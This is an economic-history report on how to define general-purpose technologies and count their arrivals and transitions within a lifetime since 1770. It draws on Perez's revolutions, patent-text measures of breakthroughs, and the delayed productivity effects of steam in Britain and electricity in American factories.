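# How many transformative technologies arrive in one lifetime, and what several AI-driven transitions would mean

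## What counts as a general-purpose technology, a transition and a generation?

A general-purpose technology is used across most of an economy, keeps improving for decades, and makes many further inventions possible. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. Economists took up the term in the 1990s, when most formal growth models still treated technology as a single number that rose over time. Some economists now apply the term to artificial intelligence (AI).

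Even historians who agree on every date can disagree about how many general-purpose technologies one generation lives through, because the count depends on three choices. The first is which technologies to include. Some economists admit only steam, electricity and information technology since the Industrial Revolution, while others find about two dozen over the whole of history. The second is whether a technology counts once it becomes practical or only once the economy has finished reorganizing around it, which may be decades later. The third is the length of time. This report takes a generation as 25 to 30 years (roughly the gap between parents and their children), a working life as about 45 years, and a lifetime as about 80. These lengths are conventions, but a lifetime is about three generations long, so switching from "generation" to "lifetime" can triple the count.

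### From three characteristics to six

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea of a general-purpose technology in a 1995 paper, "General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?". Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, reduce it to three traits. The technology spreads to most sectors, it improves over time and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent. The last trait distinguishes it from a merely popular product. An electric motor, for example, gives a factory owner a reason to redesign the factory rather than a finished solution. Owners of redesigned factories then buy more motors, the extra sales pay for better motors, and better motors open up further uses.

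Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as a contrast. Productivity grows faster while people are adopting it. Once the market is saturated, growth returns to its old rate, but output per hour remains higher.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey set out a longer checklist of six required characteristics in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* and illustrate it with electricity.

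| Characteristic | Electricity |
|---|---|
| It develops together with the technologies that support it | Cheaper current gave firms a reason to build power stations and transmission lines, which made current cheaper still |
| It makes many other inventions possible | Household appliances, radio and the computer all depend on it |
| Some of those inventions change economic, social or political life | Electrified factories mass-produced the family car, and the car helped to create the suburb |
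| It has no close substitutes | Fast mail could stand in for the telephone, but nothing could stand in for the computer |
| It has many uses, or one use that spreads across most of the economy | A city-wide power failure stops nearly everything |
| It starts out crude and develops | About two centuries of work on electricity and magnetism came before the telegraph |

Factories best show how electricity changed production, and cheaper energy was only part of the benefit. In a steam-powered plant, a central shaft drove all the machines, so those that used the most power had to stand close to it. Once each machine had its own motor, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. This change, together with new tools that could cut pre-hardened steel, led to Ford's assembly line, which brought very large productivity gains as it slowly spread.

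Bekar and colleagues also suggest a thought experiment about substitutes. They imagine removing electricity altogether, letting everyone switch to the best substitute that present knowledge allows, and counting the technologies that disappear. That count roughly measures how general electricity has become. A technology does not qualify on promise alone. Hydrogen fuel cells have many of the right features, but when the paper appeared they were not efficient enough for use across the economy.

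The paper gives two definitions of a general-purpose technology. Under the stricter one, the technology "has many uses" across most of the economy, while under the looser one it only has to be "widely used" there. Railways meet only the looser definition, because almost every industry came to depend on them but they do just one thing, which is to carry goods and people along a track. The printing press, the three-masted sailing ship, the motor vehicle and the airplane also meet only the looser definition.

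Bekar and colleagues prefer the looser definition because they want to study how several of these technologies overlap, compete and feed one another. They point out that a very narrow definition usually leaves at most one per economic epoch. Reserving the term for epoch-making technologies therefore more or less guarantees, before any look at the history, that a lifetime will contain one or two of them. The looser definition raises the count just as automatically, so a count carries little information unless its author says which definition produced it.

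### Should economic effects be part of the definition?

None of the six characteristics concerns output or productivity, but other economists include these in their definitions. Jovanovic and Rousseau say a general-purpose technology must be "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact". *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, also includes higher productivity throughout the economy in its definition.

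Bekar and colleagues leave economic effects out of their definition because including them would make it circular. If a technology qualifies only once it has changed the whole economy, researchers can't ask whether such technologies always do so, or under what conditions they fail to. Bekar and colleagues compare this with older growth models, in which better technology raised productivity by assumption. Economists later noticed periods when technology improved but productivity did not, and they couldn't use those models to study why, because such periods could not occur in them.

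The history of electricity suggests they are right to worry. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares the use of electric power in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century. It finds no general productivity boost, and gains that varied widely between countries. If a technology had to raise productivity to count as general-purpose, electricity might qualify in one country and not in its neighbour, although factories in both were installing much the same motors.

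Bekar and colleagues count the laser as a general-purpose technology because astronomers, shops and hospitals all use it, and many later developments could not have happened without it. Yet it caused little upheaval because, they argue, it fitted into the existing structure of the economy (factories, firms, skills and institutions) and did not force people to rebuild any of it. The laser therefore presumably would not count under Jovanovic and Rousseau's definition.

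Which approach is better depends on what the count is for. Someone who wants to know how many upheavals to expect before retirement cares about effects, and will find a list that includes the laser of little use. But effects take decades to appear, so a definition that requires them cannot classify a new technology until the question is nearly settled. It is more workable to define the technology by its characteristics and then ask separately how much reorganisation followed.

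### Field's objection

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the category of general-purpose technology is very useful, because a technology's range of uses need not match its economic importance. In a 2011 passage that Bekar and colleagues quote, he points out that the felt-tipped pen has all sorts of uses but was only a marginal improvement on existing pens. His other example is the cotton gin, a machine with the single purpose of separating cotton fibre from seed, which arguably had large consequences for total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined).

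Bekar and colleagues agree that the cotton gin was a narrow invention with enormous effects. Their account allows for such inventions but does not class them as general-purpose technologies. This is consistent, but it means that a count of general-purpose technologies will miss some inventions that changed many lives, so it cannot serve as a count of all important inventions.

Bekar and colleagues exclude the felt-tipped pen because it has many close substitutes, but a stronger reason is that it is hard to name any cascade of later inventions that began with it. Such a cascade is central to every version of the concept, including the one that Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) adopt in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*. They drop the requirement of having no close substitutes, arguing that almost every accepted general-purpose technology has had substitutes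 of some kind, and they cite the competition between gas and electricity for British homes in the 1930s. Bekar and colleagues could fairly answer that gas can heat a room but cannot run a computer, but then whether a technology has close substitutes depends on a judgement about which uses matter.

Bekar and colleagues argue that the term is useful even though some technologies are borderline cases. Economists talk of capital-intensive industries and oligopolies, although no exact ratio of capital to labour or number of firms defines them. Jovanovic and Rousseau, from the other camp, similarly acknowledge that most technologies have all three of the traits they list to some extent, so general-purpose technologies differ from others in degree.

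Researchers have disagreed about how to use data to decide which technologies are general-purpose. In 2004 Moser and Nicholas used patent citations to test whether electricity qualified. They concluded that it did not, because later patents cited electrical patents less often, and from a narrower range of fields, than the theory predicts. Bekar and colleagues reply that citations record legal relationships. The patent for a television or a household appliance does not usually mention that the device needs electricity, and many changes in factory layout were never patented. They seem plainly right about electricity. They are less convincing when they add that research can show that a technology is general-purpose but can hardly ever show that it is not, because somebody may later find the missing characteristics. They accept that a claim becomes dubious if the evidence never turns up. Even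 so, this rule makes it easier to add technologies to the list than to remove them, so a high count deserves some suspicion.

Field also questions whether steam, electricity and computing are similar enough to belong in one category. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* gives this doubt some support: steam was a new source of power, while the internet made communication easier, and each such technology has its own distinct benefit. Bekar and colleagues reply that every abstraction hides differences and that this one has proved useful in models of growth. That may be enough for a modeller, but it is less reassuring for someone counting the technologies in a lifetime, because the count gives electricity and the laser equal weight.

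### Arrivals, transitions and changes of growth regime

Counting general-purpose technologies also requires dating their arrival, the period in which they become practical enough for wide use. This often comes well after the first invention. Thomas Edison invented his incandescent bulb in 1879 and a large central power station was running in New York by 1882, but Jovanovic and Rousseau put the arrival of electricity in 1894. They date a technology's arrival to the year its adoption reaches one per cent in the median industry. They measure adoption of electricity by its share of horsepower in manufacturing, and adoption of information technology by the share of computers and software in the capital stock. This rule puts the arrival of information technology in 1971, the year of Intel's first microprocessor, although people had already used mainframe computers to correctly predict the winner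 of the 1952 presidential election. Jovanovic and Rousseau claim only that the one per cent threshold treats both technologies alike, not that it is the correct one.

Bekar and colleagues think any single date for the arrival of a general-purpose technology is somewhat arbitrary. In their view, the electronic computer was clearly not one in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but its status in between is debatable. An arrival is therefore better treated as a period of years.

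A transition is the reorganisation of the economy around a general-purpose technology, from its arrival until most of the productivity gain has come through. Productivity gains are hard to trace to one cause, so Jovanovic and Rousseau date the end of an era by when the adoption curve flattens. US adoption of electricity levelled off in about 1929, some 35 years after the technology arrived. Adoption of information technology was still rising when their data ended in the early 2000s. Bekar and colleagues object that the electricity era cannot have ended in 1930, because so much later invention depended on electricity. That dependence is real, but a technology can remain in use for centuries after the economy has finished adjusting to it.

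Even with only these two technologies, small changes in the question change the answer. Someone who lived from 1890 to 1970 saw one arrival and one full spread of adoption. Living one more year would have added a second arrival. The thirty years from 1935 to 1965 included no arrival and no completed adoption, yet few people who lived through them would call them technologically quiet, which is some argument for a longer list of technologies.

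A change of growth regime is a much larger event, in which the growth rate of the world economy rises many times over and stays higher, as happened with farming and again with industry. Garfinkel (2023) makes a similar distinction in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, treating electricity and the digital computer as general-purpose technologies and reserving the word "revolutionary" for changes on the scale of the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions.

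A prediction of several AI-driven changes in one lifetime could refer to any of these levels, and evidence for it at one level does not support it at the next. The laser arrived without much of a transition. Electricity went through a long transition, but Garfinkel still does not rank it with farming. He argues that AI is already beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology, but that it would become a revolutionary one only if it ultimately replaced human labour in most domains.

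## How many such technologies has one lifetime contained since 1770?

Since 1770, an 80-year life in a leading economy could have included anywhere from none to five or more general-purpose technologies, depending on when the person lived and how the technologies are counted. Counting only steam, electricity and information technology, and each only after the economy has finished adjusting to it, gives none or one. Counting arrivals from a longer list gives three to five in each of the three lives compared below, and more if some recent candidates are added. Scholars who group technologies into revolutions mostly find one or two revolutions per lifetime.

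### Lists of technologies and lists of revolutions

The broad list comes from *Economic Transformations* (Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, 2005), a history of Western economic growth since farming began. Ten of its 24 entries, from the domestication of plants to the printing press, came before the Industrial Revolution. The other fourteen are the steam engine, the factory system, the railway, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine, electricity, the motor vehicle, the airplane, mass production, the computer, lean production (the low-inventory methods of Japanese carmakers), the Internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology. The list omits the laser, although the same three economists counted it as a general-purpose technology in their later review.

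The narrow list contains only steam, electricity and information technology, and some scholars who use it have doubts about the last. Bekar and colleagues point out that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who originated the concept, counted more broadly from the start and thought every historical period had a handful of such technologies.

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies how innovations spread, counts technological revolutions instead of technologies. *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (Perez, 2009) defines a technological revolution as a cluster of interdependent technologies that can transform the rest of the economy. Each revolution has a cheap input that almost every industry can use, such as coal or oil, and brings new infrastructure and new ways of running a business.

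Perez identifies five technological revolutions and dates each from a single event. The first began in 1771 with Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford in England, and the second in 1829 with the trial of the locomotive *Rocket* for the Liverpool–Manchester railway. The age of steel and electricity began in 1875 with Andrew Carnegie's Pittsburgh steel plant, the age of oil and mass production in 1908 with Ford's first Model T, and the age of information in 1971 with Intel's microprocessor.

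These five revolutions do not match the technologies on the broad list one to one. The 1908 revolution alone includes the internal combustion engine, the car, the airplane and mass production. A technology can also belong to more than one revolution. Electricity, for example, reached factories and city streets in the 1875 revolution but did not reach homes generally until the 1908 revolution.

Earlier economists, including Nikolai Kondratiev and Joseph Schumpeter, looked for "long waves" of about fifty years in prices and output. Perez instead follows the spread of technologies. Her approach avoids a long statistical dispute over whether such waves exist, but makes her five dates harder to test, because each marks an event she judges important rather than a measured change.

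Other scholars count differently. Perez and Murray Leach (2022), in *Technological Revolutions*, survey the rival schemes:

- The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes two industrial revolutions, one in eighteenth-century England and one that began in the 1870s.
- Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also have two, but theirs are the replacement of muscle power in the Industrial Revolution and the replacement of mental work from the 2010s.
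- The economist Robert Gordon has three, beginning in 1750, in about 1870 and in 1960.
- Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, has four, beginning in 1784, 1870 and 1969, with a current one that he does not date.

Ayres (1989), in *Technological Transformations and Long Waves*, counts five, as Perez does, but he starts the fourth in the late 1930s, while Perez starts it in 1908.

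Perez and Murray Leach argue that nobody can show one of these schemes to be correct, because each is a theory its author built to answer a particular question. This seems right, so the number of revolutions in a lifetime depends on the scheme chosen. Someone who lived from 1870 to 1950 saw no revolution begin by Brynjolfsson and McAfee's count, one by Mokyr's, Gordon's or Schwab's, and two by Perez's or Ayres's.

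### Three lives of 80 years

The table below applies the broad list, Perez's dates and the narrow list to three lives. The broad list dates most of its entries only to a century or part of one, so placing them in a lifetime takes some judgement.

| Life | Arrivals on the broad list | Revolutions that began, by Perez's dates | Completed transitions on the narrow list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 to 1850 | Three or four: steam engine, factory system, railway, perhaps the iron steamship | Two: 1771 and 1829 | None |
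| 1870 to 1950 | Five: internal combustion engine, electricity, motor vehicle, airplane, mass production | Two: 1875 and 1908 | One at most: electricity |
| 1950 to 2030 | Four or five: computer, lean production, Internet, biotechnology, perhaps nanotechnology | One: 1971 | One at most: information technology |

Steam was in wide use by 1850, but the economy had not finished adjusting to it. According to Ayres, steam engines at first supplemented water power in factories and only later replaced it. Gordon thinks the first industrial revolution took the whole nineteenth century to spread.

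The electricity transition was complete before 1950 if it ended when adoption levelled off in about 1929. Gordon groups electricity with running water and the car, and thinks these innovations took until the 1970s to spread. By his dates, nobody who died in 1950 had seen the transition finish. Information technology may not have delivered most of its gains by 2030. A strict reader could therefore count no completed transitions in any of the three lives.

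Counting arrivals on the narrow list gives one per lifetime: steam, then electricity, then information technology. At the other extreme, adding nanotechnology, the laser and robotics, which Bekar and colleagues describe as an emerging general-purpose technology, raises the count for 1950 to 2030 to seven. People who agree about what happened in those 80 years can therefore count either no completed transitions or seven arrivals.

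The count also depends on the year of birth, and a few years either way can change it. By Perez's dates, someone born in 1829 who lived to 80 saw three revolutions begin, in 1829, 1875 and 1908. Someone born in 1876 who lived as long saw only one, in 1908, because the next began fifteen years after their death. A person can also be too young for an arrival to mean much. Someone born in 1770, for example, was a baby when Arkwright's mill opened.

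Few people lived the middle life in full, since many of those born in 1870 died long before 80, a large number of them in childhood. A shorter life affects the count of transitions more than the count of arrivals. Someone who died in 1920, at 50, had seen electric light, cars, airplanes and Ford's assembly line, but not the levelling-off of electricity use in industry.

The table also describes only the leading economies. Perez places the start of her first two revolutions in Britain, the third, in 1875, in the United States and Germany, and the last two in the United States. Countries that industrialised later adopted the same technologies at different times, sometimes closer together.

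### The computer as a hard case

The computer is difficult to assign to a lifetime because Bekar and colleagues place its arrival only somewhere between 1950 and 1990. Someone who died in 1950 missed it, and someone born that year had seen it by the age of 40. For someone who lived from 1895 to 1975, the answer depends on how many uses the computer needed to have before it counts as having arrived. Historians could disagree about that even if they agreed on every machine built in those years.

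Dating the computer from its invention would not help much, because the machine kept changing. Bekar and colleagues observe that an electronic computer in 1945 was very different from one in 1950 or 1955. They make a similar point about electricity. Commercial power needed the dynamo, the alternator, the transformer and transmission lines, and none of these was the critical invention by itself. If the first electronic computers of the 1940s counted as an arrival, someone who lived from 1870 to 1950 would have seen a sixth arrival. But those machines had changed very few people's work by 1950, so counting them would stretch the meaning of "arrival".

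Scholars' dates for the start of the information revolution are closer together. Gordon chooses 1960, Schwab 1969, Perez 1971 and Ayres about 1975. All fall well inside the life from 1950 to 2030, so the disagreement does not change the count in that row of the table. It does affect the count for people who died in the 1960s or early 1970s.

Observers at the time also found the computer hard to classify. In 1989, near the end of the period of doubt, Ayres still grouped computers with air transport, consumer electronics and pharmaceuticals as peripheral technologies of the post-war decades. He thought that together they had not been important enough to replace steel, cars, oil and electricity as the engine of the world economy. He suggested that thirty years of investment in computers might only then be starting to pay off. People may therefore be unable to tell whether a technology is transformative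 while it is arriving, even when they know it well.

The broad list counts the Internet separately from computers, although it could not exist without them. The narrow list groups both under information technology. For someone born in 1950, the same two inventions therefore count as two arrivals on the broad list and one on the narrow list.

### What the text of patents adds

All of these counts depend on a scholar's judgement about which technologies mattered. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) looked for important inventions more mechanically, using a computer to compare the text of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. They reasoned that a breakthrough patent would differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones.

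The method starts by weighting each term in a patent, with high weights for terms that appear often in that patent but rarely in earlier ones. It leaves out later patents because an influential patent's terms can become common after it is published. For example, Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which later appeared in tens of thousands of patents. A standard method would give the phrase a low weight because it is common across the whole collection, and this would make Tesla's patent look ordinary.

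The next step gives every pair of patents a similarity score between 0 and 1. A pair with no terms in common scores 0, and a pair that uses the same terms in the same proportions scores 1. Most patents have little to do with each other, and the median score for patents up to 20 years apart is only about 0.08. The researchers then add up each patent's similarity to those filed in the five years before it and in the ten years after it, and divide one sum by the other:

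importance = similarity to later patents ÷ similarity to earlier patents

Dividing a patent's similarity to later patents by its similarity to earlier ones distinguishes Tesla's patent from a 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system. The General Motors patent resembles many later patents, but it also resembles earlier ones, so its ratio is unremarkable. Tesla's patent has a higher ratio because it mainly resembles later patents.

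Language and the number of patents both change over time, so Kelly and colleagues adjust each patent's score for the average in its year. They define breakthroughs as the top 10 per cent of all patents by adjusted score, then divide the number granted each year by the population of the United States.

The result has three waves. The first, from 1870 to 1880, included the telephone, electric lighting and railway improvements. The second, from 1920 to 1935, was strong in plastics and other chemicals. The third, from 1985 onwards, was strong in computing, genetics and telecommunications. In the journal version of the study, which has the same title, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) describe the waves more loosely as the 1880s, the 1920s and 1930s, and the period after 1980.

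Someone who lived from 1870 to 1950 therefore saw two waves, and someone born in 1950 has seen one. These numbers match Perez's, which gives her scheme some support because the study's method does not rely on her theory. The timing and the inventions match less well. The wave of 1920 to 1935 began twelve years after the Model T, and its most prominent inventions were chemicals, not cars. It looks more like Ayres's fourth transformation, in which plastics, synthetic fibres and drugs play a large part. The study has no data for most of the life from 1770 to 1850.

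To check the method, Kelly and colleagues gathered about 250 patents that other lists describe as historically significant. On average, these ranked higher than 74 per cent of all patents. Ranking by citations, the usual measure of a patent's influence, put them above only 54 per cent, even though the citations covered a much longer period. But the method made some large mistakes, placing pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

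Two other weaknesses matter more for counting general-purpose technologies. The comparison stops after ten years, so it can miss inventions whose influence came slowly, as it often does with general-purpose technologies. And when firms in a field begin to patent more of their work, as software firms have done, earlier patents in that field gain many similar successors and may look more influential than they were. This could partly explain the most recent wave.

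The timing of the waves is also in some doubt. *Which revolution is more historic*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes the same research but puts the biggest surge in the early to mid-1800s, with vulcanised rubber, the elevator and the sewing machine. It mentions another wave in the late 1800s and one in the past two decades, but none in the 1920s and 1930s. If that version is right, someone who lived from 1870 to 1950 saw one wave rather than two. The patents are useful evidence that invention comes in bursts, but the number of bursts is still unclear.

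### Did one generation already live through several?

The late nineteenth century is the best historical candidate for a time when several such technologies arrived together. Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and technology, dates this burst of invention from 1867 to 1914, about one working life. Ayres dates his third transformation from 1870 to 1895, roughly one generation.

In those 25 years steel replaced iron as the main engineering material, the oil and electric power industries began, and engineers developed the internal combustion engine. Steel, petrol and the new engine made the car possible. Chemists turned coal tar from the gaslight industry into dyes that replaced vegetable dyes in textiles. Refiners of lamp oil needed sulphuric acid, which helped the chemical industry grow. The telephone, the bicycle and moving pictures also date from this period. The list for the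 years since 1950 looks rather short by comparison.

As Perez and Murray Leach explain, Gordon judges a technology by whether it makes goods cheaper and better and reduces hard work on the job and at home. By this measure, he thinks nothing compares with the century after 1870, when American homes got electricity and running water and families got cars. Growth was fastest and living standards rose most between 1920 and 1970. Gordon thinks this could happen only once, and he considers the information revolution minor by comparison.

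American productivity figures are consistent with this account. Ayres reports that output per worker grew by 0.5 per cent a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, 1 per cent a year from 1850 to 1890, and 1.9 per cent a year in the 1890s, then almost as fast until 1929. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the new technologies.

Gordon's low opinion of the information revolution is less convincing, because he may have judged it too early. He made the argument in 2012, when the revolution was 52 years old by his own dating. The revolution of 1870 reached the same age in 1922, at the start of its best half-century. An economist who compared that revolution with steam in 1922 would have missed most of what Gordon now admires about it.

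A more basic question is whether the late nineteenth century saw several changes or one large one. Ayres argues that inventions cluster because they depend on each other, as when the car could not be built until the engine, the fuel and the steel were available. If he is right, the five arrivals between 1870 and 1950 were connected. The motor vehicle and the airplane both needed the internal combustion engine, and the car was the leading product of mass production. A forecaster who treated the five as independent when estimating how often such technologies arrive would overstate the evidence.

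Some economists have doubted that the clusters exist. Schumpeter argued in 1939 that major innovations bunch together and drive long waves of growth. Simon Kuznets replied a year later that Schumpeter had not shown this. Ayres thinks later research has strengthened the case for clusters, though he says his own study adds no new evidence for them. The patent waves partly support him, but they include a gap from 1880 to 1920, when the car and the airplane appeared.

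People can also see inventions arrive without living to see all their results. Gordon's second revolution lasted from about 1870 to the 1970s, which is longer than an 80-year life. Someone born in 1870 was 50 when its best years began and, even with a long life, missed the last twenty of them. The historian David Landes, whom Perez and Murray Leach quote, wrote that the Industrial Revolution transformed Western life "in the span of scarce two lifetimes". He meant that this was fast, but it also means that no one person saw the whole transformation. The late nineteenth century therefore shows that one generation can see many technologies arrive, but not that it can live through several complete transitions.

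### Mokyr's doubts and the problem of recent technologies

The high counts all depend on the broad list, whose contents Mokyr (2006) questioned in his review of the book. He describes a general-purpose technology as a technique that complements many others, and complains that readers must decide how many others are enough. The list includes ships but not the screw, though almost every machine contains screws. He asks why the wheel should qualify but not the ball-bearing, the pulley or the lever. He also finds "factory production" too vague to count as a technique.

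Mokyr thinks the list conflates two kinds of generality, and the distinction between them is useful for the table. Electric power and microprocessors go into making many other goods, while a ship or a printing press has only one product (transport or printed matter), which many people use in different ways.

Alexander Field had also raised the point about screws, and Bekar and colleagues later replied that screws have close enough substitutes in all their uses. They keep ships and railways on the list because they prefer a looser definition, which raises the count for a lifetime but does not show how large each change was.

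The table looks quite different without the entries that Mokyr's objections put in doubt, which are the four forms of transport (railway, steamship, motor vehicle and airplane) and the three ways of organising production. The life from 1770 to 1850 then keeps only the steam engine, the life from 1870 to 1950 keeps electricity and the internal combustion engine, and the life from 1950 to 2030 keeps the computer, the Internet and biotechnology. The count now rises from one life to the next instead of peaking between 1870 and 1950. Mokyr did not propose this cut, but it shows how much the broad count depends on disputed entries.

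Mokyr notes that the book treats steam as the only general-purpose technology between 1760 and 1830, and as a fairly minor factor in the Industrial Revolution. Someone born in 1770 could therefore have reached 60 having seen only one such technology arrive, and it had so far done little to the economy as a whole. But the claim that steam was the only one fits poorly with the list, which also dates the factory system to the late eighteenth century.

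The rise towards the present needs caution, because people know the recent past in more detail and divide its technologies more finely. Iron is one entry despite thousands of years of use in everything from ploughs to bridges, while the computer and the Internet are two entries within a few decades. If the Internet counts as part of computing, the shortened list for 1950 to 2030 falls from three to two. This problem is greater for claims that change has sped up over thousands of years.

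There has also been less time to see whether recent candidates fall short of their promise. The list already included nanotechnology in 2005, as a technology of the twenty-first century, before anyone could know how widely industry would use it. In 2018, Bekar and colleagues still described nanotechnology and biotechnology as emerging. By their own rule that promise alone is not enough, nanotechnology should not have been listed so early.

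A list can also miss technologies that turn out to be more general than anyone expected. Bekar and colleagues give the computer and the Internet as examples, and say that engineers often design such technologies for a few specific purposes and are surprised by the wider uses. A list made in 1950 would probably have left out the computer, and a list made today may leave out something of similar importance. The count for the lifetime ending in 2030 is therefore the least certain of the three.

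## How long does one technology take to change an economy?

Steam made its largest contribution to British growth 80 to 100 years after James Watt patented his engine. Electricity transformed American factories about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened, and American productivity surged about 25 years after Intel's first microprocessor. The delays had different causes. Steam engines stayed expensive to run for decades. Existing factories were the main obstacle to electricity, and the way offices organised their work was probably the main obstacle to computing.

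### Steam in Britain

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added each year to the growth of British output per worker between 1760 and 1910. He counted two effects. Workers had more steam equipment, and steam power itself became cheaper as engineers improved it:

contribution = (steam equipment's share of national income × growth of steam equipment per worker) + yearly saving from cheaper steam, as a share of national output

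Stationary steam engines, which drove mills and pumped water from mines, illustrate the calculation. From 1870 to 1910 steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and income from the engines was about 2.2 per cent of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of 0.09 percentage points a year. Over the same forty years the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. For the 9.66 million horsepower in use by 1910, that saved about £38 million a year, or 1.84 per cent of national output. Spread over forty years, the saving adds another 0.05 points a year, for a total of 0.14.

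Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships. The table gives the results in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

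Watt patented his engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect between 1850 and 1870. Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years in one passage and about 100 in another; the two figures match the start and end of that peak.

Steam power spread slowly because early engines burned too much coal. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, less than half of what older engines used. High-pressure steam cut this to 5 pounds, but only in the middle of the nineteenth century. Tin mines in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, had used high pressure decades earlier. Lancashire's textile mills had cheap coal and little reason to copy them until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. Water power therefore remained competitive, and in 1830 it still supplied as much horsepower in Britain as steam did. Ships took even longer to switch because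 early steamships had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo. Steam voyages from Britain to the Far East made commercial sense only by the 1890s.

The delay is much shorter if it is counted from the opening of the Liverpool–Manchester railway in 1830, since railways made their largest contribution 20 to 40 years later. If the railway is treated as a separate technology, as it is in the broad list, steam transport was not especially slow.

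Another economic historian, Robert Fogel, argued that this kind of calculation overstates a new technology's contribution. Without steam, investors would have put their money into something else and earned a normal return, so he would count only the savings from better technology. By that rule, steam's peak contribution falls from 0.41 to 0.21 points a year, but the peak still comes between 1850 and 1870. The estimates also leave out indirect benefits, such as the advantages firms gained from clustering in industrial cities. Crafts thinks these too came mostly after 1850, so the late date of the peak looks secure.

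The small size of steam's effect is more surprising than its date. British output grew by 2.4 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873, partly because the workforce grew. Even at its peak, steam supplied only a modest share of that growth, and in 1870 farming and most services hardly used it. Crafts concludes that steam never dominated British growth in the nineteenth century.

### Electricity in American factories

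Economists know the history of factory electrification largely through Paul David, who used it to explain a puzzle about computers. In the late 1980s productivity was growing slowly even though many inventions seemed to be appearing, including microelectronics, lasers, fibre optics and biotechnology (David 1990, *The Dynamo and the Computer*). David (1989) had already pointed out that industrial countries went through something similar about a century earlier, while they were adopting the dynamo (the machine that generates electric current).

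Factory owners adopted electricity in stages:

1. They replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. This changed the source of power and little else.
2. They divided the shafting into sections and gave each section its own motor, which drove a group of related machines. Engineers called this "group drive". Owners often simply added the motors to the equipment they already had.
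3. They put a separate motor on each machine, an arrangement called "unit drive", and removed the shafts and belts.
4. They built new factories to suit the motors. A building that no longer had to hold up heavy overhead shafting could be lighter and have a single storey, with the machines in the order of the work.

The last two stages brought most of the gain. Materials moved through the plant faster and no longer travelled back and forth between departments. Managers could also change one part of the factory without shutting down the rest, because the machines no longer shared a shaft. *From Shafts to Wires* (Warren Devine, 1983) dates the whole shift from steam-driven shafts to motors on individual machines to between 1880 and 1930.

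This gain appeared late in the productivity figures. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by only 0.2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1919. It then grew by 5.3 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929, and by slightly under 2 per cent a year from 1929 to 1937. Factories already got just over half of their power from electricity in 1919, so adoption was halfway complete before the surge began. By 1929 the share was nearly 80 per cent.

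The surge reached almost every branch of manufacturing. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, and the exception had grown unusually fast in the decade before. Factories also needed less capital for each unit of output, as one would expect if they were saving on shafts, belts and heavy buildings. But the surge was mainly industrial. Productivity rose by about 22 per cent over the decade in the private economy as a whole, and by only about 14 per cent on farms.

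David and Wright give two main reasons for the wait. First, electricity from central power stations became cheap only after about 1914, once utilities were no longer controlled by individual towns and could build large regional networks. Second, owners of working steam-powered factories had no good reason to scrap them. It was only when investment conditions improved in the 1920s that many firms built new electrified plants.

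They also think technology alone cannot explain the surge. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war and then new laws ended this, and by the early 1920s the hourly wages of industrial workers were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years before. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which suited electrified plants because one unreliable worker could disrupt the whole flow of production. The surge therefore came from electrification and the end of mass immigration, which happened to coincide. Had immigration continued, the gains from electrification might have been slower or smaller. The war may also have delayed the building of new factories, in which case some of the growth of the 1920s would otherwise have come earlier.

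Britain and Japan offer a partial check. In British manufacturing, total factor productivity growth rose from 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937. In Japan it rose from 2.2 per cent a year to 4.3 per cent in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2 per cent. Both surges were much weaker than the American one. The Japanese figures are disputed, since an older set of estimates shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the years before and after. These results are broadly in line with the earlier finding that electric power brought no uniform boost across five industrial countries.

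Britain and Japan adopted electricity faster than the United States once they began in earnest. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright suggest that later adopters can copy a finished technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. The United States therefore took about 40 years partly because it went first.

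### Computing from 1987 to the mid-2000s

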